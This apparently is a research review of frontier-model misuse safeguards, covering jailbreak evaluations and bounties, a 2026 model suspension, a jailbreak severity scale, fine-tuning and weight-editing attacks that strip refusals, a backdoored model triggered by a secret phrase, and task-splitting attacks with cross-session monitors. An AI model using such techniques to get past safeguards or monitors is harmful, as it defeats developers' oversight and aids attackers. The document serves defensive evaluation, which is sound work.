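The institute's (AISI's) result is the most worrying because its specialists attacked the final launch version and were still making progress when time ran out. They were working on changes that they thought might make the attack succeed on full-length tasks. AISI warned against using the time taken to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its testing window was compressed and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. As of November 23, AISI had listed no follow-up on these safeguards among its red-team posts.

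AISI got further with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, finding a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in multi-step use, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Safeguards have nevertheless improved. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations.

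#### What the bounty can and can't show

Anthropic estimates that the public bounty's 100,000 attempts took on the order of 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each. Most were probably quick tries, unlike the sustained work that AISI and Trajectory Labs did, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with more obvious legitimate uses.

The public contest also used Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data, but the probe was fitted to Opus 4.8's activations, so Fable 5's probe could have different weaknesses. Contestants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. A paying API customer would have neither restriction, although Anthropic could close the account.

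The private bounty used Fable 5, but identity checks and the short duration limited the number of attempts. Anthropic later continued it as hourly paid work, partly because the task was so difficult that participants might lose interest.

#### The automated attacker

Anthropic also built an attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training. The attacker could run the target model for up to 400 turns per task and back up or start again after a block, which makes it more realistic than the bounty in this respect. It completed 73 percent of the short tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57 percent on Opus 4.8, both with default safeguards, but only 5 percent on Fable 5.

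This is the clearest evidence that the new safeguards work. Fable 5 is the most capable of the three models, so without the safeguards it should have completed the most tasks. Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining 5 percent a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. However, the result applies to an attacker about as capable as Opus 4.7, and a stronger one might do better.

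Other outside testers had little success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed. ALICE, another testing company, found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently but couldn't complete any of its assigned tasks. A partner that Anthropic doesn't name tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked.

### Comparisons by outside researchers

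Anthropic chose the tasks and most of the testers for those exercises. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, provides a more independent comparison. It tested four companies' models in July 2026, using attacks based largely on publicly known techniques. The study counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

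| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every area tested. The full report supports a narrower claim, that $58 was enough to develop a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. Timm and colleagues found none that was universal in biology.

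The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate of the minimum cost using their tools. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which may matter most against a well-defended model. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested adaptive attacks and found that they accounted for about 92 percent of the confirmed successes against Fable 5.

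Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested AI models with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from misinformation to malware. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. The two kinds of automated attack that Franco ran on all three Anthropic models succeeded 2.72 percent of the time against Fable 5, 5.76 percent against Opus 4.8 and 8.19 percent against Fable 5.1.

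The higher overall rate for Fable 5.1 may not mean that its safeguards got worse, because most of the subjects lie outside the areas that Anthropic's special classifiers cover. The overall rates therefore mainly reflect how the models themselves handle harmful requests. On exploit development and ransomware, attacks on both Fable models had success rates near zero. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

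Against the most successful kind of attack, Fable 5 was safer than Opus 4.8 mainly because it replied less often. It replied to 56 percent of attempts, compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, the attack succeeded about equally often, at 9.7 percent for Fable 5 and 10.1 percent for Opus 4.8.

0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found that 130 of them worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. It expected the Fable 5 count to rise, because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0DIN had finished testing it.

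#### Fable 5.1

The safeguards also held up in tests of the next version. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but didn't find a universal jailbreak or get a complete exploit from that model alone. It did get four exploits when it also used a second model. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, the company that ran the earlier bounties with Anthropic, tried to get useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

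In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks, because a critical one must be universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model.

### The June 2026 suspension

People began claiming to have broken Fable 5 almost immediately after its launch on June 9. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes one hacker's claim and Anthropic's response that it was not a real jailbreak. A report from Amazon had much larger consequences.

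Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly discussed the issue with US officials and raised concerns about frontier models in general.

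On June 12, the US government imposed export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

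Anthropic complied but objected. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

#### Weaker models could do the same

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work of the kind its safety margin blocks as a precaution, and no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

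Even so, it worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about this within days of the model's return.

The 99 percent figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a variation on it. Anthropic also had the advantage of making the fix while nobody could use the model. If someone finds a serious jailbreak in a model that people are using, attackers could exploit it until Anthropic fixes it.

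On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is evidence that the original safeguards were not generally weak. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to future models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

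### A scale for jailbreak severity

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

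The draft that Anthropic published scores a jailbreak on four questions.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other available tools do the same | It significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
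| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The total determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula understates the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

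If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and it gets CJS-0, even if it is public and works every time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

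### Does a bypass matter only if it gives uplift?

Anthropic's central claim is that a bypass is dangerous only to the extent that it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. This is a sensible starting point, because if a freely available model will find the same flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it barely slows an attacker but may stop a defender from fixing it. A government that withdrew a model over every bypass, however minor, would soon have withdrawn them all, since no developer knows how to prevent every bypass.

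The claim is harder to apply to a new jailbreak, because testers have to infer what the technique could unlock from the examples they have. If they try it only on easy vulnerabilities, which weaker models will also find, they will measure no gain even if the technique would also work on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can exploit. Under the draft scale, scoring would then stop before anyone rated the technique's breadth. Testers should therefore try each new technique on tasks that weaker models fail before scoring it zero.

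#### The government's concern

This uncertainty is the best argument for the government's caution in June. Three days after launch, officials had little evidence of how far Amazon's technique might extend. AISI's testers had taken only about two days to go from single answers to parts of longer attacks, so a narrow bypass can lead to a broader one.

The model behind the gate was also much more capable than any the public had used before. As the Firefox results showed, Mythos 5 without safeguards was far better than Opus 4.8 at completing exploits. It also completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once it had access to them. If Amazon's technique had unlocked those abilities, waiting for a full investigation could have been a serious mistake.

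A short pause for Fable 5 therefore seems defensible, even though the jailbreak turned out to be minor. But the order was badly suited to the problem, because a jailbreak works equally well for Americans and a ban on foreign nationals would have left many potential attackers with access. The order also disrupted Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had permission to do the work that the bypass unlocked. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which discloses a tie to Amazon's board, argues that such interventions should follow a predictable process. An agreed severity scale could help, especially if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

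#### A moving baseline

Uplift also depends on how well other companies guard their models. An attacker blocked by Fable 5's gate can try Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Timm and colleagues jailbroke for less than $300. The gate therefore improves security mainly on tasks that Fable 5 does better than every weakly guarded model.

If each developer measures uplift against its competitors' models, one company's weak safeguards give the others a reason to allow more. But a developer that blocks what everyone else allows mainly inconveniences its own honest users. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all frontier developers, which would make the weakest models harder to exploit.

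The baseline also rises over time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites an AISI finding that two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. One of them, GLM-5.2, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so the strongest models still had a substantial lead. If competitors keep catching up at that rate, a jailbreak that gives large uplift now may give little within a year. A request gate can't keep a capability scarce once competitors match it, but the delay gives defenders time to find and patch flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

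## Does selective degradation survive fine-tuning?

Someone who can retrain a model can try to train the safeguard away rather than look for a clever prompt to get around it. Outside researchers have attacked more than a dozen defences against this kind of retraining. Most failed, sometimes because the attacker trained for longer and sometimes because the attacker repeated the same attack and got a better result by chance.

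### Early tests

It has been clear since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo much of a model's refusal training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave 330 harmful requests to two chat models and had GPT-4 grade the answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo received the most harmful grade on 1.8 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 88.8 percent after a twenty-cent fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open Meta model, the rate rose from 0.3 to 50 percent after five training steps, and to about 80 percent with 50 or 100 examples.

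Even harmless training data weakened the refusals. One pass of training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5 to 31.8 percent and Llama's from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate differs from the one above because each dataset used different standing instructions to the model.) A law firm that only wanted to teach a model its house style could therefore make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

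Researchers have designed some defences to withstand fine-tuning. TAR trains a model against simulated attackers, and RepNoise trains a model to turn its activations on harmful questions into noise. In its developers' tests, a RepNoise model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two defences, RepNoise and TAR, by repeating the developers' own attacks on the released models. They ran each attack five times, changing little more than the random order of the training examples. At two of the learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as a model with no defence. TAR had lowered its model's score on the WMDP biology questions to the level of guessing, and its developers had reported that three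 attacks of 1,000 steps failed or only partly succeeded. When each of these attacks was repeated, the best run brought the score back above 60 percent, close to the original model's. An attacker can keep the best run and discard the others, so a defence that only works on average isn't much protection.

The same researchers looked at why TAR sometimes worked. In some attacks, the first few training steps produced very large gradients, which probably disrupted the weights and damaged the model. A modest change to the training schedule avoided this, and the attack then succeeded consistently. Fine-tuning on harmless biology text, which TAR was supposed to leave alone, also restored much of the score.

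TAR had also done more damage to the model than its developers' tests suggested. The protected model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent. The model often gave garbled answers to questions as basic as "What is microbiology?"

### TamperBench

These defences were hard to compare because each came with its own tests. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, cite a review that found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences lasted several hundred. Hossain's team built a common test and applied it to 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights.

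The test covers nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they comply with a harmful request. They excluded any result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because a broken model is little use to an attacker.

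For every model, at least one attack pushed the harm score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights ended between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models did no better in a smaller trial, where fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with defences built in. The undefended model reached 0.88 under its worst attack. CRL, a refinement of circuit breaking, reached 0.87, although its average was somewhat lower than the undefended model's when the fine-tuning data was harmless (0.26, compared with 0.35). TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but much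 of TAR's apparent safety may be due to a general loss of capability.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights each. On two of the models, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended level. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and attackers still reached harm scores of 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

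Some developers designed their defences for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried a mild attack, with at most 64 fine-tuning steps and data that was 98 percent harmless. They tuned two of the defences to resist it. After this tuning, Booster, which trains a model so that a harmful fine-tuning step makes little progress, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On the Llama base model, it lowered the score only to 0.41. Under a full-strength attack, harm scores with the tuned defences reached at least 0.82 on every model.

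Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tested dangerous knowledge instead of refusals and followed eleven models through 500 steps of fine-tuning. Their score is in effect the average, over the whole attack, of

safety × capability

where safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. A model has to be safe and useful at the same time to do well. Among three defended versions of Llama 3 8B, the best was latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while it trains. It scored 0.321. TAR came last with 0.145, because the model's general ability had collapsed. But an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, and with only 100 questions per test, a lead of 0.005 is too small to mean anything.

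### Why longer training wears defences down

An attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) tested six defences on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It fine-tuned each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful questions and answers, going through them three times in 3,375 steps. It did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In all 72, the model ended more harmful than it began, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale.

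After three passes through the data at the highest learning rate, the six defended Llama-3.1-8B models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference. Results on the other models varied more, as these runs at the highest learning rate show. General ability is the average score on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability before attack | General ability at the end |
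|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | 0.24, after a peak of 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | 0.07 or less throughout | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing when its activations are disturbed, but an attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training ruin the model, but the attacked model lost only a little general ability.

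VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily, and on Zephyr it held up better than any other defence. But it had already greatly reduced Zephyr's general ability, which scored 0.66 without a defence. On Qwen3, harmfulness rose despite VAA, and the model's ability fell to roughly the level of guessing, so it would be of little use to an attacker.

#### Leaving the protected region

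Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and found that each one prepares for a limited attacker. One common design trains the model to stay safe under any small change:

minimise over θ: the largest value of L(θ + δ) for any δ in Δ

Here θ is the released weights, L is the model's error on safe and useful behaviour, δ is a change to the weights, and Δ is the set of changes the defender prepares for. Suppose Δ covers every change up to size 1, and each training step moves the weights by 0.01 in roughly the same direction. The defence covers the first 100 steps. By step 200 the total change is well outside Δ, where the defender never trained the model to behave safely.

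Other designs have similar limits. TAR simulates attacks of 64 steps, while outside testers ran 1,000. SEAM links harmful progress to a loss of general ability, but nothing maintains that link once an attacker starts changing the weights. The attacker chooses the length of the attack after release, when the defender can no longer change the defence. Simulating longer attacks helps, but PATCHER's gains from doing so levelled off around 300 steps.

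This explanation fits the results well. But Zloczower and colleagues measured each model's harmfulness and ability, not how far it had moved from its released weights, so their experiment doesn't prove that leaving the region caused the failures. They also ran each attack with a single random seed and didn't test TAR or SEAM.

### Attacks that skip the training

A defence against retraining helps only if the attacker has to retrain. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried two attacks on TAR and SEAM that involve no training. One removes the refusal direction from the weights, and the other supplies the first words of the model's answer.

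Editing was the much stronger attack. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, it raised the success rate against a SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B from 2 to 73 percent, compared with 85 percent against the ordinary model. On two other sets of questions, the success rate passed 90 percent. SEAM's developers had found similar results before they added more varied refusals to its training.

TAR held up better, with the attack succeeding on 26 percent of BeaverTails questions. Its other results are harder to interpret because Kuo and colleagues report both 33 and 77 percent for the same attack on another question set, HarmBench. The rates also somewhat overstate the attacker's success, since a question counted as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. But an attacker who used separate questions to pick ten versions in advance would still get about 85 percent of the full success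 rate.

Kuo and colleagues propose adding the editing attack to a defence's training, but this lowers the attack's success rates by only 10 to 20 percent.

### A limit on slowing the attacker down

All of these tests leave open the possibility that a better defence would hold. Rosati and colleagues rule this out for defences that, like SpecDef, work only by slowing training. Their argument has four steps:

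1. A defender can slow training by setting traps (poor solutions that training gets stuck in), by putting the released weights far from the ones the attacker wants, or by increasing the curvature of the loss.
2. Traps are rare in large networks, hard to find and easy to escape. Distance doesn't help much either, because a pretrained model is already close to weights that do well on most tasks. That leaves curvature.
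3. If inputs have a limited size and the other parts of the network can amplify a signal only so much, then only the weight matrices can increase curvature without limit. The defender has to make them stretch their inputs by a huge factor.
4. An attacker can divide that stretching among several layers. If the largest factor in the network is M, and the attacker replaces each layer with k layers, each one needs a factor of only

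M^(1/k)

For a network of n layers, this adds at most (k − 1) × n layers. If M is a million, setting k = 3 reduces the largest factor to 100, and training can run at a normal speed again. If the defender raises M a thousandfold, to a billion, the attacker needs only k = 5 to get below 100, which adds two more layers per original layer than k = 3 does.

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a model with 360 million weights. Undoing the defence at its strongest setting required a model about ten times as large. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and the time for each training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

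The proof assumes an attacker who understands the defence, and it covers only defences that rely on slowing training down. SEAM is designed to make harmful training destructive as well as slow, so the theorem doesn't show that it must fail. The proof's second step is also weaker for data filtering, because a model that never learned any virology may be far from the weights an attacker wants, even if it is close to the weights needed for other tasks.

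### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

When customers fine-tune a model through a hosted service, the provider can screen the training data, add its own examples, test the finished model and filter its answers. The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo give some idea of how well the first three work.

OpenAI's screening of training data caught none of the attacks by Qi and colleagues. Its public moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful requests. GPT-4 flagged all 100 harmful examples when the researchers asked it to judge them, so better screening would have stopped the crudest attack. But the researchers also wrote ten training examples with no openly harmful content. None of the tools flagged these examples, and fine-tuning on them raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 87.3 percent.

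Adding safe examples helped more. Mixing 100 refusals into the 100 harmful examples lowered the rate from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, still far above the original 1.8 percent. Testing the finished model is less reliable, because an attacker can train it to pass. One model gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3 percent of the same requests when they included a secret phrase.

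*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI, February 2025) reported similar attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune at the time. The attacks raised each model's harmfulness score from no more than 6 percent to over 80 percent. Google's service did not block harmful data before training. OpenAI and Anthropic screened for it, but the attackers got past both.

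Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these attacks, though not more sophisticated ones. The main advantage of a hosted service is that it can run a separate output classifier, which the customer can't switch off and which keeps working however readily the tuned model complies with harmful requests. A probe might need more care, because fine-tuning changes the activations it reads.

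The models in these tests are all old now, and output classifiers have improved a great deal since, so the 80 percent figure is a poor guide to how well such an attack would work today. Data screening is probably still the weaker check. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues still listed training data that slips past a provider's moderation as a known threat, although they ran their own tests on open models.

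### Measuring the attacker's cost

"It took 66 steps to break" is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps the attacker would have needed anyway. A ratio makes the comparison explicit:

cost ratio = C(restore) / C(learn)

C(restore) is the amount of training needed to bring back a blocked capability. C(learn) is the amount needed to teach it from scratch to a similar model that never had it. If the ratio C(restore)/C(learn) is near 0, the defence only hid the capability. At 1, the model's earlier training gives the attacker no head start, which is the most that removal can achieve. A ratio above 1 would mean that the subject is harder to teach to this model than to one that never had the capability.

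Figures from Rosati and colleagues allow a rough calculation. They fine-tuned several models until each scored over 60 percent on the WMDP biology questions. One was the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which can stand in for a model that never learned the subject. At the highest learning rate they used on all of these models, reaching that score took the following average number of steps:

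| Model | Steps to pass 60 percent | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 10 | 0.08 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 23 | 0.18 |
| RepNoise | 33 | 0.26 |
| TAR | 66 | 0.52 |
| Filtered training data | 126 | 1 (by definition) |

By this measure, RMU saved the attacker more than four-fifths of the work of teaching the subject from scratch, and TAR saved about half.

The ratios are only approximate. The filtered model has a different design from the others and started at 41 percent, well above chance, so a model that truly lacked the knowledge might have taken longer. The ratios also depend on the learning rate. At a rate one-third as high, the filtered model had reached only 48 percent after 510 steps, while TAR still took 66 steps, which puts TAR's ratio below 0.13. Part of that difference may come from the filtered model's design, since models of that type learn little at low rates.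 The table is the more useful comparison because an attacker would choose the setting that takes the least training for each model.

An attack can be easy even when the ratio is high. Anyone who can fine-tune a model of this size can easily run 126 steps. The filtered models also withstood far more steps in their own developers' attacks, so step counts depend heavily on the details of the attack. Developers should therefore report the ratio along with how much compute and work the attack takes in absolute terms, including the work of finding suitable training data.

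### What would count as surviving

No defence can hold against unlimited training, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could build a dangerous model from scratch. In their 2024 evaluation, Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing from the way safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model's weights resist attack could likewise specify which attacks it covers and how much training they involve.

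Judging by the failures above, a credible claim would need to meet several conditions:

- The defence holds against the best of many attempts with varied settings, up to the stated amount of training.
- Testers attack an undefended model in the same way, so that readers can see how much the defence adds.
- The protected model is still good at ordinary tasks before anyone attacks it.
- Attacks that need no training fail too.
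- Benign fine-tuning still works, including on subjects close to the dangerous one.

The last condition makes the degradation selective, but most of the independent tests didn't measure it. SpecDef fails it by design, and TAR's garbled answers about microbiology suggest that it would do poorly too. VAA on Zephyr stayed safe for 3,375 steps but falls short on ordinary ability. Data filtering has held up best against retraining, but it isn't selective.

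A defence that met a lower standard, preserving refusals only through ordinary fine-tuning, would still be useful for honest users. The law firm isn't trying to remove its model's refusals, so such a defence would protect the firm and its clients. CRL's better results with harmless data are a small step towards that.

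## Does selective degradation survive composition?

An attacker can sometimes get past a gate without breaking it, by combining several uses that it correctly allows into one that it should block. They might spread a project over many harmless questions, divide the work between two models, or train an open model on a guarded model's permitted answers. Composition also affects developers who apply several restrictions to the same model. Restrictions that each work alone may interact badly, and users with different restrictions can share the outputs they get.

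### Splitting a task into harmless requests

Suppose a harmful project needs five pieces of information, and students or engineers ask for each one every day. Blocking any one piece would mostly inconvenience honest people, so a request gate lets all five through. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that a model could resist every jailbreak and still be open to this kind of misuse, because no single answer breaks the rules.

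They measure the danger by what the attacker learns. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. Then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

If an attacker's confidence in an answer rises from 10 to 90 percent, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 2. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the attacker still has almost no idea which answer is right.

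The researchers tried this on WMDP biology and chemistry questions that a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe. A small attacker model typically asked six questions of a larger model guarded by the same classifier, then used the replies to answer the original question. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak. Splitting also triggered the classifier less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. The advantage in chemistry was smaller, and with Mistral-7B it could have been due to chance.

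#### The cost of capping leakage

Glukhov and colleagues also ask what a guarantee against splitting would cost. If a developer limits each answer to a leakage of ε, they prove that k answers together leak at most

k × ε + (a term for how strongly the answers depend on one another)

One way to respect the limit is to answer at random, with probability

t = ε / (largest leakage that any one answer could cause)

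and otherwise return nothing. Suppose the developer wants total leakage below 1 over 100 requests, and the answers are independent. Each answer may then leak 0.01. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, the model can reply only 0.01 / 0.5 = 2 percent of the time, and honest users covered by the mechanism lose 98 percent of the benefit.

More sophisticated mechanisms might do better, but the researchers prove that any such cap also limits what honest users can learn. The limit is tightest for people whose questions are close to the forbidden ones, such as the vaccine researcher.

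This is a large sacrifice, and much of it comes from judging each request without remembering earlier ones. A provider that kept track of past requests could answer freely until someone had nearly completed a dangerous set.

#### Tests on recent models

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that earlier benchmarks for AI agents didn't explicitly test splitting a harmful task into harmless steps. Their benchmark, DecompBench, consists of harmful tasks designed to be split this way, into steps that an agent can run.

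Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much it helps an attacker to send the pieces of a harmful task separately. They gave nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same pieces of two harmful tasks, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary device. Attacks succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when all the pieces arrived in one prompt, 26 percent when they arrived one at a time in a single conversation, and 37.4 percent when each had its own session. Refusals also caused a smaller share of the failures as the pieces became more separated.

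An attack counted as a success if it met half the items on a checklist, so the 37.4 percent includes unfinished work. Splitting made no meaningful difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. An expert divided the tasks in advance, and an attacker without the relevant knowledge might struggle to do the same. The results show that splitting can help against some models, but they are weak evidence of how much it would help a novice with a harder task.

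### Monitoring across requests

Providers can respond by looking at requests together. The retention rules for Mythos-class models and the separate classifiers on long tasks both rely on this. How well it works depends on how much of the attack is visible to the monitor.

#### Within one conversation

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built 582 conversations in which an agent completes a harmful task that has been split into parts, and 583 benign counterparts. They recorded whether and when each monitor first raised a flag. A well-timed flag falls inside a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal.

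The table gives results for four monitors built on Gemma 4, an open Google model. Each monitor could wrongly flag up to 10 percent of the benign conversations.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| What all the requests add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
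| Suspicious passages extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early and would still have stopped the attack, so the gap between the columns is less alarming than it looks. But many of them fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and a reviewer who opened the case then would have little evidence to act on. The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same conversations they used for scoring.

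False alarms are a bigger problem, because a rate of 10 percent would be far too high for a live service. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because the researchers built the benign conversations as counterparts to the harmful ones. However, when the agent refused at the first harmful step, so no harm occurred, monitors that evaluated its actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations on most models.

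#### Across one user's sessions

Isak and Dressman propose a monitor, also called Magnet, for a user who opens a new session for every piece. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components the user has obtained. The monitor combines the marks with a logical OR, so a component stays marked once any session has supplied it:

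(1, 0, 0) OR (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

This user has two of the three components. The monitor raises a flag when the total reaches a chosen share of the list. Harmless sessions add nothing to the total, and the user's stated reasons don't matter.

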